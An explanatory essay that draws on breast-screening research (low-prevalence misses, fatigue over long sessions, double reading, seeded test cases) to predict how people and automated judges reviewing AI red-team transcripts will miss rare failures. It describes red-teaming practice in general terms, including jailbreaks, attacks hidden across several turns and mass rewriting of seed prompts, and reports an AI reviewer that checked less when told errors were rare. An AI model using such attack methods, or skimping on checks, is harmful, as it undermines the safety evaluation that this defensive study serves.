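# Fatigue, independence and double reading: what screening radiology suggests for AI red teams

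## What screening readers and AI red teamers do

AI red teaming means probing an AI system to find harmful, unsafe or unintended behaviour before others do. The term comes from military war games, in which a "red team" plays the enemy. Many exercises now target large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They range from a few people typing awkward questions to programs that write thousands of attacks and grade the replies. In either case, people still have to decide which answers count as failures and how much to trust the grading.

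Breast cancer screening has involved similar work for decades. Radiographers take mammograms (breast X-rays) of healthy women every one to three years, and a specialist checks them for signs of a tumour and nearly always finds none. Researchers have measured how often these specialists miss a cancer, whether they get worse over a long session, how much a second opinion adds and how software prompts change their decisions. Research on red teamers is much more recent, and there is much less of it. How much of the radiology research applies to red teaming depends on which parts of the two jobs are alike.

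### The screening reader's work

A reader examines a mammogram and decides whether the woman needs further tests. *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Radboud University, describes the routine in the Netherlands. The reader sees at least four images, two views of each breast, and compares them with earlier ones where these exist, because a suspicious spot that has stayed the same for years is less worrying. Two radiologists assess every case independently and put each breast into one of five categories, three of which lead to recall, meaning the woman is called back for further tests. If the two disagree, one of them looks again and can ask a third radiologist to decide, a step known as arbitration. At the hospital the woman has more imaging and, if the suspicion remains, a biopsy, in which doctors take a small sample of tissue for a pathology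 laboratory to test for cancer.

Double reading, in which two people examine the same case, is normal in most of Europe and in Australia, while American radiologists mostly read alone. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest two readers, with consensus or arbitration when they disagree. The guidelines also suggest that each person read between 3,500 and 11,000 mammograms a year, based on evidence of very low certainty.

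Screening readers work quickly. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) used the recorded times of 438,484 readings in Norway in 2024, excluding any longer than ten minutes, and found a median of 25 seconds and a mean of 41. In *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014) estimated that English readers get through about two women's mammograms a minute. They read in batches of 30 to 50 women's mammograms, typically without a break, and may do more than one batch in a sitting. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe the work as highly skilled and pressurised, but also repetitive and "frequently intellectually nonchallenging".

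Screening finds cancer in fewer than 1% of women. The Norwegian programme found it in 0.63% of examinations in 2024, and NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026) reports 9.0 cases per 1,000 women screened for 2024/25. In the Netherlands, 874,391 women took part in 2024. Readers recalled 20,002 of them (2.3%), and 6,303 (0.72% of participants) had cancer, so about two in three recalls were false alarms. At the Dutch detection rate, a reader who keeps to the European range would see roughly 25 to 80 cancers a year.

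Roughly 2,200 more Dutch women a year learn that they have breast cancer within two years of a negative screen. These are interval cancers, meaning cancers that surface between a negative screen and the next one, and screening programmes count them as misses. By this count the Dutch programme misses about one cancer in four, but that overstates how many the readers themselves miss. Gommers cites studies that re-examined the earlier images and classed only 14% to 35% of interval cancers as missed. Others had grown since the screen, were hidden behind other tissue or had left only minimal signs.

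### Three tasks in a red team

Red teaming has no equally settled routine. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes a lack of consensus on its scope, its structure and the criteria for assessing it. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods (38 manual and 190 automated) and found that some ask people only to write prompts, while others separate prompting, judging and reporting. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) divide the work further, into exploring, inspecting, reflecting, reporting and a later review of the combined findings. A comparison with radiology only requires distinguishing between devising attacks, judging transcripts and checking what automated tools report.

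Red teamers devise attacks by thinking up inputs that might make the system misbehave. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of attack prompts. Twenty saw red teaming as a search through a space too large to cover, which one described as "all combinations of the possible text". The other two, who came from language processing, saw it as classifying text, by recognising offensive or self-contradictory content. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 practitioners in China, who typically hypothesised risks, designed tests, ran them and then proposed fixes. One safety researcher started the day by reading about new threats, then went to meetings, planned tests, simulated attacks and wrote a report. Programs can do part of this work, usually by altering a set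 of seed prompts, as *PersonaTeaming* (2026) explains. One of the Chinese red teamers had ChatGPT rewrite scraped misinformation into many variants, and the whole team adopted the method.

Each attack leaves a transcript, a record of what the attacker sent the AI system and what the system said or did. Judging a transcript means deciding whether it shows a failure. One practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had helped run a competition that produced more than two million chats. Only eight of the 22 practitioners in that study mentioned any human evaluation. Because there can be so many transcripts, teams use an automated judge, a model or program that labels each one as a failure or not. Some of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed judge against fixed lists. At one social media company, a team of four divides up a list of banned keywords and looks for them in machine-written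 comments.

Red teamers check automated tools to decide whether to believe their labels and reports. One practitioner in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues passes results through a machine, then a set of rules, and finally "human eyes". Another hired online workers to check whether a classifier's labels were good enough to trust. Of the 15 red teamers whom Ren and colleagues asked about automated tools, 11 had high hopes for them but did not rely on them.

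These interviews are good evidence of how people describe their work but weak evidence of how common each arrangement is. Ren and colleagues recruited only in China, and more than half of their participants had under a year's experience. Fifteen of the 22 people in the other study were PhD students, and only three of the invited industry practitioners agreed to take part. The accounts also go out of date quickly. One interviewee said the field had existed for a year and a half, since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, which would date the interview to around mid-2024. The distrust of tools may have faded since then. The auditors Park and colleagues studied in 2026 often accepted a tool's assessments with little change.

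### Measuring a reviewer

The same few measures apply to mammogram readers and transcript reviewers. Suppose a red team has 1,000 transcripts and 20 of them contain a real failure. The table shows invented results for one reviewer at two levels of caution.

| | Low threshold: reported | Low threshold: passed | High threshold: reported | High threshold: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures (20) | 18 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
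| Harmless transcripts (980) | 98 | 882 | 20 | 960 |
| All transcripts (1,000) | 116 | 884 | 34 | 966 |

Prevalence is the share of cases that contain a real target, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the reviewer finds, which is 18 of 20 (90%) at the low threshold and 14 of 20 (70%) at the high one. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the reviewer correctly passes, which is 882 of 980 (90%) at the low threshold and 960 of 980 (98%) at the high one. Overall accuracy is nearly useless when targets are this rare, because someone who passed all 1,000 transcripts unread would be right 98% of the time.

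The decision threshold is how much evidence a reviewer needs before reporting a case. Gommers explains it with signal detection theory, a framework from psychology. The reader forms an impression of how suspicious each case is, on a continuous scale. Cases with a real target tend to score higher than cases without one, but the two groups overlap, so the reader has to set a threshold somewhere on the scale. Lowering it catches more targets but raises more false alarms. Both halves of the table are consistent with a single reviewer whose threshold moved but whose ability to tell failures from harmless transcripts stayed the same. To compare abilities independently of the threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, which is 1 for perfect discrimination and 0.5 for guessing.

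The right threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error. American radiologists recall about 10% of women, compared with 2.3% in the Netherlands, and Gommers attributes part of the gap to fear of the legal consequences of missing a cancer. The Dutch counts imply that the programme as a whole has a sensitivity of about 74% and a specificity of about 98%, close to the values for the high threshold in the table.

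Low prevalence also makes each report less likely to be correct. At the low threshold, only 18 of the 116 reported transcripts (16%) are real failures; at the high threshold, 14 of 34 (41%) are. If prevalence fell from 2% to the Dutch cancer rate of 0.72%, about 6% of the low-threshold reviewer's reports would be correct, even with the same skill.

### The argument from radiology

The case for borrowing from radiology has four premises: real targets are rare, missing one has serious consequences, the reviewer repeatedly makes the same kind of judgement, and the reviewer's tools make errors of their own. If all four hold for a red-team task, red teamers probably make the same kinds of errors as screening readers, and the remedies that work in screening are probably worth trying.

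Failures are rare in some batches of transcripts and common in others, because the red team partly controls how often they occur. The 71 auditors studied by Park and colleagues, who attacked a shopping assistant, succeeded in 4.0% of attempts when they worked unaided and 14.2% with AI help. Even the lower figure is more than four times the rate of cancer in European screening. A batch of strong attacks on a weak model might consist mostly of failures, while routine tests of a well-defended model might contain almost none. When a person checks a tool's work, the failure rate they see also depends on which transcripts they review. If the reviewer in the table were an automated judge set to the high threshold, 41% of its reports would be real failures, a far higher proportion than the share of cancers in a screening list. The 966 transcripts it passed would contain six failures, or 0.6%, which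 is almost exactly the Norwegian cancer rate. Someone who rereads the transcripts a judge passed is therefore in the screening reader's position, while someone who only confirms its alarms is closer to the hospital doctor who sees women after recall.

A missed cancer does serious harm, and the harm is fairly uniform in kind. Ten years on, 96% of Dutch patients diagnosed at an early stage are alive, against a relative survival of 13% once the disease has spread. The harm from missed AI failures varies far more. One interviewee pointed out that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, may produce bomb-making instructions that are fictional and pose no real risk. Another gave priority to illegal advice over fake news about celebrities. Sensitivity to serious failures therefore matters more to a red team than sensitivity to all failures. Fear of lawsuits lowers an American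 radiologist's threshold for reporting a possible cancer, but pressure from a boss could raise a red team reviewer's threshold for reporting a failure. One red teamer told Ren and colleagues that on the fifth day of a test the boss hinted that the defending team should win, to avoid trouble later.

Judging is clearly repetitive. One participant in the Chinese study called extensive labelling of harmful material mentally exhausting and compared it to sitting through a psychological experiment for an hour or two. Of the 22 practitioners in the other study, 19 worked on single exchanges of one prompt and one reply, which are short and uniform. Longer conversations resemble screening less, because an attacker can hide the purpose of a request across several turns, and following the whole exchange takes a judge longer than a 25-second reading. Devising attacks is usually more varied, and Feffer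 and colleagues found engagements that lasted anywhere from thirty minutes to two weeks. But managers can make this work monotonous too. One outside expert received a government-compiled list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and had to write prompts to see whether a chatbot would reproduce them.

Practitioners readily listed the tools' faults. Simple keyword matching flags harmless text and misses harmful text, and an AI judge can score the same prompt differently each time. One interviewee complained that researchers adopt such judges without first testing them properly. Mammography software similarly sometimes marks normal areas as suspicious. The premise therefore applies to judging whenever the reviewer sees a tool's label, and it is the reason checking exists. Tools can cause a different problem when people devise attacks. Park and colleagues found that suggested prompts introduced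 auditors to new strategies but could also narrow what they tried next.

On balance, judging and checking resemble screening closely enough for its findings to serve as predictions, at least where failures are rare and the items are short. Devising attacks is too different, because nobody can count the attacks that would have worked, so sensitivity can't be calculated. In screening, a reader has a fixed set of cases, and once follow-up is complete the programme can estimate how many cancers were in it. A tired or unimaginative attacker may well find less, but the attacks they never tried leave no record to review.

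### Where the comparison fails

Screening programmes can use pathology and years of follow-up to learn, fairly reliably, which decisions were wrong. This standard is imperfect, because experts disagree about whether an old image should have raised suspicion, and some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm. For most transcripts, however, red teams can only check one person's judgement against another's, and those judgements can be unreliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on the human ratings used in training AI models, reports that prompts with the same dangerous content but different wording received harm ratings up to 100 points apart. For technical material, it recommends review by experts, since ordinary raters may not know enough about reactors or software exploits to judge the danger. Some failures can be checked objectively, such as whether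 a chatbot has produced a banned keyword, even if people disagree about which words should be banned.

Red teamers don't always agree on what counts as a target. Feffer and colleagues found some instructions that didn't define harmful output and others that listed categories with criteria for each. Two practitioners told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that it is hard to judge whether a model violates copyright when it supplies the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song on request. One removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known test set because its labels did not fit his understanding of the law. Another, working abroad, was unsure how to treat questions about smoking cannabis, which his home and host countries regulate differently. Some replies open with a refusal and then supply the harmful material. When two radiologists disagree about whether a tumour is present, at least one is wrong, but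 two red teamers who disagree may each be applying a reasonable definition. A third reviewer would then be choosing a policy rather than correcting a mistake.

Red teamers' targets also change in a way that tumours do not, because developers repair known weaknesses and each new model version fails differently. A radiologist's experience of thousands of mammograms remains useful the following year, but a red teamer's experience may not. One practitioner called the whole field a "moving target", and another's manager told the team to skip any strategy already documented online, assuming that engineers would have fixed it. That assumption is risky because a technique that fails on one model can work on the next, and if the team ignores old attacks, nobody will notice when a repair stops working.

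Red teamers have one advantage over radiologists, who can ask for extra views but cannot run the same examination a hundred times with small changes. A red team can repeat an attack, reword it and try it on other models. The practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed wanted attack records complete enough to replay after a fix. Repetition matters because a prompt may succeed on one run and fail on the next, so a single transcript is weak evidence of how often the failure occurs. It also gives reviewers more than one chance to catch a weakness. If the same weakness appears in three transcripts and a reviewer with 70% sensitivity makes independent errors on each, the chance of missing it in all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. But a reviewer who does not recognise that kind of harm will miss it in every transcript.

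## Why rare failures are missed

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if each target is just as easy to see. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It refers to the share missed, so by this measure a reviewer who overlooks 3 of 10 failures does worse than one who overlooks 10 of 100.

### From the laboratory to the clinic

Experiments in the 1960s suggested that people watching for brief signals miss a larger share of them when the signals are rare. An X-ray, unlike a brief signal, stays on the screen until the viewer moves on. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, a vision researcher at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, and two colleagues tested whether people still miss rare targets when they can look for as long as they like. Wolfe's review *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) describes the experiment, in which untrained volunteers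 searched for tools in pictures of overlapping objects that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. (Wolfe's review gives the lower prevalence as 2%.) Later experiments found the same pattern with letters, driving hazards and skin lesions.

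Volunteers searching for tools have no training and nothing at stake, so Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) repeated the comparison with radiologists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. They chose 100 mammograms, 50 showing a cancer and 50 from women who remained free of cancer for at least two years. Over nine months, they added these cases, under invented names, to the routine work of 14 radiologists at one hospital. Each case went to a single radiologist, and the additions raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

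The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. They raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. They missed 15 cancers in the clinic. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The signs were therefore visible to colleagues from the same practice.

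The two settings differed in more than prevalence. A laboratory reader knows that a false alarm will not send a real woman for more tests, which might make reporting easier. Evans and colleagues think motivation should have had the opposite effect, since readers would try harder for patients who seemed real. The sample was also small, and 15 misses out of 50 are compatible with a true miss rate of about 19% to 44%. But a test that varied only prevalence is hardly possible, because radiologists in the clinic would notice if half their patients had cancer, and no laboratory could ask them to read thousands of healthy cases.

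Some kinds of target are also rarer than others. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Part of that gap may be because players had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like.

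### Two thresholds

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed an explanation now known as the multiple-decision model. The searcher picks one place in the image and gathers evidence there. If the evidence passes the decision threshold, the searcher reports a target. Otherwise, they move to another place and repeat. After a certain amount of searching without a find, called the quitting threshold, the searcher gives up and answers that nothing is there.

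When targets are rare, people need more evidence before they call something a target, and they stop searching sooner. Both changes lower sensitivity, and their effects multiply. Suppose a reviewer normally reaches 90% of the targets before stopping and recognises 95% of those, for a sensitivity of about 86%. If rarity lowers these figures to 70% and 85%, each change may look modest on its own, but sensitivity falls to about 60%.

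Wolfe and Van Wert found that the decision threshold and the time people took to answer "absent" both changed with prevalence, while the ability to tell targets from other objects did not. Eye tracking supports the idea of a quitting threshold. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects per image as targets become rarer. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, when the experimenters made targets appear early, people went on to spend over three seconds less on empty images than in a control experiment, a fall of 25%. However, prevalence had little effect on timing in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), where students searching for simulated tumours took about 15 seconds to call an image empty whether 4% or 44% of the images contained one.

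There is stronger evidence that rarity shifts the decision threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity raised the threshold by 1.8 standard deviations on average and had no reliable effect on discrimination. There was no sign that professionals were less susceptible than novices. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so the true average is probably lower.

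Researchers usually express discrimination as d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average target and the average harmless case on the reviewer's scale of suspicion, measured in standard deviations. To calculate it, they convert the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into positions on a normal curve and subtract the second from the first. The invented transcript reviewer in the previous section has a d′ of about 2.6 at both levels of caution. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment had a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, and Chen and Howe interpret this difference as a sign that rarity does reduce discrimination for mammograms. But early quitting could produce similar figures without any loss of skill. If the clinic readers had given up too soon in a fifth of cases, their hit rate would have fallen from 88% to 70% and their false-alarm rate from 27% to about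 22%, close to the 20% that Evans and colleagues observed.

### Why reviewers set the thresholds there

In ordinary life the low-prevalence effect is sensible. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* points out that nobody should spend much energy looking for lions in Minneapolis. A reviewer who wants to make as few errors as possible should report a case only when a failure is more likely than not. At a prevalence of 50%, any evidence that favours a failure is enough, but at 1% the evidence must favour one by more than 99 to 1. This rule treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold at 1% should be the same as the one for 50%.

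*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies similar reasoning to when to stop checking AI-written work. It treats checking as a search in which the chance of having found an existing error after *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. A checker who weighs time against the harm from errors should spend κ ln(*q*/*q*†) minutes on each draft. Here *q* is the share of drafts with an error, and *q*† is the share below which checking isn't worth the time. The cut-off *q*† equals κ/(*c* − *R*), where *c* is the harm from a missed error and *R* is the work of repairing one, both measured in minutes.

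In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it is as bad as losing 600 minutes, so *q*† is about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the checker should spend about 12 minutes on each and will find 92% of the errors. If only 1% do, the best checking time drops to 50 seconds, and the checker will find just 15%. A rational checker can therefore show a severe low-prevalence effect. If missing an error is ten times as bad, the best checking time at 1% returns to about 12 minutes. A red team looking for rare but catastrophic failures needs reviewers to check for as long as that greater harm warrants, and telling them to be accurate does not specify this.

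Lijo's formula uses the error rate that the checker believes. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that compared figures in short briefs with company filings. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The result is not direct evidence about people, but it suggests that a careless remark in an automated judge's instructions about the expected failure rate could weaken its checking.

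People can learn from feedback that targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues found larger threshold shifts in experiments where people were told after every image whether they were right, probably because most of the messages confirmed that an image was harmless. Without feedback the effect is weaker, and in some sorting tasks it reverses. For instance, people deciding which research proposals are unethical start to count milder cases as unethical when clear ones become scarce. Transcript reviewers rarely get reliable feedback, and "harmful" is loosely defined, so they might also start to count milder cases as harmful when clear ones are scarce.

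Reviewers can miss rare cases even when they know the rate in advance. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The students knew the proportion of cancerous cells before each block and got no feedback during the main task. At 10% prevalence, they missed 51% of the cancerous cells. A majority vote among seven students missed even more, because voting amplifies whichever answer most people give, and most gave the wrong one.

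Some researchers have attributed missed rare targets to haste rather than poor judgement. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people in rare-target experiments often knew they had seen a target but had already pressed the wrong key, and that they caught many of these mistakes when they could correct their last answer. Chen and Howe note that allowing corrections did not remove the effect of rarity in harder searches. An undo button is easy to add and worth having, but it will not help a reviewer who read a harmful transcript and judged it harmless.

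### Misses with other causes

Some misses have causes other than rarity. Radiologists who have found one abnormality in an image are less likely to report a second, a pattern known as satisfaction of search. In one experiment that Wolfe describes, people looked for the letter T among Ls. Finding a light-coloured T made them less likely to find a dark one in the same display. Searchers do sometimes stop because the first find satisfies them, as the name suggests, but later work found that this is not the main explanation. The first find can also use up attention or memory, or steer the search towards similar targets. In mammography, *Why we still miss breast cancers* gives the example of a reader who finds a tumour in one breast and overlooks another in the opposite breast.

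Satisfaction of search, in which finding one target makes a reader more likely to miss another, can occur even when every case contains a target, so making targets more common would not prevent it. A transcript reviewer might flag an insult near the top of a long conversation and miss working exploit code further down. Asking for a verdict on each category of harm, instead of one for the whole transcript, would at least force the reviewer to consider the other categories.

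People also overlook things they were not asked to find, even conspicuous ones, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Wolfe and two colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, which are small, round and white, and placed a picture of a gorilla in one scan. Only four reported it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) notes that many of the others had looked straight at it. Shin also cites a more realistic case, in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning in the eye when asked whether the patient had melanoma.

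The cause here is the task, since nobody had told the radiologists to look for anything but nodules. A red team that checks transcripts only against a fixed list, like the Chinese team with its banned keywords, similarly risks missing any harm that is not on the list. Automated judges may share the problem. Shin gave four language models written radiology cases that mentioned both a lung nodule and a life-threatening condition. All four reported the dangerous condition almost every time when asked for every significant finding, but in only 8% to 53% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. Stronger models have since appeared, and the gap varied so much between models that a team would have to test its own judge. In a smaller test, a separate AI critic given open-ended instructions identified every finding the models had left out.

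### Seeding known test cases

Seeding means slipping cases with known answers into a reviewer's ordinary work. It can be used to measure how many targets the reviewer finds, and to make targets more common in the hope that the reviewer will find more. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) note in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* that airports routinely add simulated threats to screeners' X-ray images. They also cite an undercover operation in which airport screeners failed to detect over 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives. Routine records could not have supplied that figure because they omit weapons that nobody notices.

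Seeding failures to measure a reviewer's sensitivity also raises the prevalence of failures. Of the 966 transcripts that the imaginary automated judge passed, six contained failures. Adding 50 seeded failures would give a rough estimate of the reviewer's sensitivity, but would raise prevalence from 0.6% to 5.5%, so the estimate would describe a different and probably easier task. To keep prevalence at 1%, as Evans and colleagues did, the team would have to spread the 50 seeds over roughly 12,400 transcripts. Evans and colleagues also inserted healthy cases, which let them measure false alarms and meant that an odd-looking case was not necessarily a cancer.

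Adding many more seeded targets probably raises detection, but it can also raise false alarms. Chen and Howe compared two ways of using the same amount of labour. In one, two students examined every image, and 4% of the images contained a target. In the other, one student examined each image, and the time saved was used to examine seeded targets, which raised prevalence to 44%. The students knew about the seeds and received feedback on them. In both experiments, students probably found more of the real targets with seeding, but in the experiment with simulated tumours, false alarms nearly tripled to about 20% and discrimination did not improve. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Only 14 students served as first readers in each experiment, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

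Epping and colleagues ran a larger test on a commercial platform where 290 people competed for small prizes by labelling blood cells. One image in three was a seed, and people got feedback only on the seeds. Of the other images, 20% showed cancerous cells. Raising the share of cancerous cells among the seeds from 20% to 50% led people to miss fewer in the other images but raise more false alarms. People apparently judged how common cancerous cells were largely from the seeds. Two of the researchers work for the company that runs the platform, though they assigned users to the conditions at random.

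The seeds also have to resemble what the reviewer might miss. Chen and Howe describe earlier work by Wolfe's group in which adding common tools helped people find a rare tool, but adding a water bottle to 44% of the images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. The same group tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and making them slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts of common targets with feedback raised detection, and those raised false alarms too. The benefit of a burst fades within a few dozen images. In studies of cervical-screening staff and newly trained airport screeners, bursts also improved the ability to tell targets from non-targets, so professionals may gain more from them than students do.

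Seeds can help even if they don't change anyone's behaviour. Epping and colleagues asked some participants for a probability instead of a yes or no, and used the seeds to correct the answers. If *p* is the stated probability, the corrected value *f* satisfies ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = α ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + β, where α and β are the values that best fit the known answers. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a stated 30% becomes 54%, so a case that would have passed counts as a target. When only 20% of the seeds were cancerous, correcting each person's answers separately raised individual misses to around 60%. A plain vote among nine people missed 28%, while averaging nine people's corrected answers and then correcting the average missed about 9%, with false alarms of about 3%.

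Reviewers may learn to recognise the seeds, and their scores would then overstate how well they find real failures. No radiologist in the mammogram experiment reported recognising one, but each saw only about seven in nine months, and a transcript reviewer might see that many in a morning. Seeds would be easy to recognise if they came from an old public collection of attacks or quoted a model version no longer in use. Fresh seeds from recent tests of the same model are safer. A team can check for the problem by comparing how often reviewers detect new seeds with how often they detect seeds it has used for months.

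### What to expect from transcript reviewers

People who read mostly harmless transcripts will probably stop reading too early and report too few failures. This is most likely when they reread transcripts that an automated judge has passed, because they have good reason to expect no failures. Stopping early should matter most in long conversations and AI agent records, where a failure can appear hundreds of lines down. A single prompt with a short reply leaves little to skip, so most misses there would have to come from reviewers needing stronger evidence before they report a failure. Nearly all the evidence from studies of people involves images, and the size of the effect in text is unknown.

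Red-team output often contains many failures, because red teams set out to produce them. Caruso and colleagues found smaller threshold shifts where prevalence differed less, so people who review this output should miss a smaller share than screening readers do. At very high prevalence, the bias reverses and people report too much.

But the problem remains even when failures are moderately common. On the labelling platform, where a fifth of the images showed cancerous cells, individuals still missed 35% to 40% of those images when the seeds had the same low prevalence. The overall rate can also hide rare kinds of failure. If 14% of transcripts contain a failure and nearly all of those are mild insults, dangerous instructions still appear in well under 1% of transcripts, and the water-bottle experiment suggests that practice on the insults won't help reviewers find them.

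## Does accuracy fall during a long session?

People miss rare targets even when they are fresh. Many workplace rules are based on the idea that they also get worse the longer they keep watching, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Screeners at European airports may view X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, and regulations for cervical screening call for a break every 10 to 15 minutes. Most of the research behind this idea comes from laboratories. The largest studies of working radiologists give it little support and suggest instead that readers become quicker and more reluctant to report anything.

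### Radar watches and the clock test

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter, describes how trained and motivated observers missed more blips on their screens as a watch went on. A 1944 Royal Air Force report found that this drop came after about 30 minutes for observers looking for submarines and 45 minutes for those looking for aircraft.

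The Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his clock test, observers watched a clock hand for two hours and reported the rare occasions when it jumped two positions instead of one. Detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more gradually after that, and he recommended shifts of no more than 30 minutes. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect.

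Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether watchers become worse at telling signals from non-signals or only raise their decision threshold. The first two studies to separate these possibilities reached opposite conclusions. In 1995, a pooled analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that discrimination fell in most of them. Critics replied that people in such experiments raise so few false alarms that the number can hardly fall when their threshold rises, which can make the statistics wrongly show a loss of discrimination. In one test of this argument, people picked out words for four-legged animals from a list that included other creatures as lures. An analysis of only the targets and lures found that the threshold rose over time but discrimination did not change. The review concludes that some of the measured losses are artefacts, but that real ones should not be ruled out.

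### The English trial

By 2024 the Medline database listed 608 studies of the vigilance decrement, but Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four that examined it in real working conditions. Their own evidence comes from CO-OPS, a randomised trial in English breast screening.

The second reader of a batch normally follows the same order as the first. If both become less alert as they read, the women at the end of the batch get two inattentive readings. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested reversing the order for the second reader. For a year at each of 46 centres, software randomly assigned each batch to be read in the same order or in opposite orders. The trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers.

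Reversing the order made no difference. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a loss of 0.02 percentage points to a gain of 0.04, which excludes the 0.05-point gain the researchers designed the trial to detect. The second reader could see the first reader's decision in 30 of the 46 centres, but the result was the same in the 16 centres where the system hid it.

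This comparison is weaker evidence against a vigilance decrement than it looks. Individual readers wanted to recall fewer women as they worked, from 6.4% at the first position in a batch to 4.6% at the fortieth. Yet reversing the order had no significant effect on the overall recall rate or on how often the two readers disagreed. The comparison between the groups did not reveal this large change in recall, so it might not have revealed a small fall in detection either. The results by position are more informative. The odds that the first reader found a cancer were almost identical at the first and fortieth positions (odds ratio 0.99, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.05).

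A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so readers may have finished before any decline set in. But many read several batches in a row. In their 2024 analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues joined these batches, counting any gap of 20 minutes or more as a break. They followed readers for up to 200 women, which takes two hours at the median speed of 36 seconds per woman. They also had three years of follow-up, so they could count many of the cancers readers had missed.

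Sensitivity did not change significantly over the 200 cases. The recall rate fell from 4.66% of women at the start to 3.99% at the fortieth case and 3.24% at the two-hundredth. The mean time per case fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds. In a programme that screens two million women a year, moving from the highest recall rate to the lowest would mean recalling 28,400 fewer women, nearly all of them without cancer.

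The data are still consistent with a modest fall in detection. The odds of finding a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 with every five further cases (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, this compounds to a fall in the odds of about 8%, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. The evidence that readers raised fewer false alarms is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they missed no more cancers.

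### Norwegian radiologists and laboratory tests

Norwegian radiologists found slightly fewer cancers later in a session. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists and treated a pause of at least 15 minutes as the end of a batch. Between the tenth and hundredth cases in a batch, the cancers that a radiologist flagged fell from 4.0 to 3.8 per 1,000 readings, and false alarms fell from 5.4% to 4.6%. That is roughly 40 fewer false alarms for each cancer that a radiologist no longer flagged. Estimated sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 86.9% between the same cases, and to 84.8% by the two-hundredth case.

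These sensitivities are too high because Backmann and colleagues had no data on interval cancers. They could count a miss only if the other radiologist had flagged the woman and further tests had confirmed cancer. If both radiologists grew less alert at the same point in a batch, some of the cancers they both missed would not appear in the figures.

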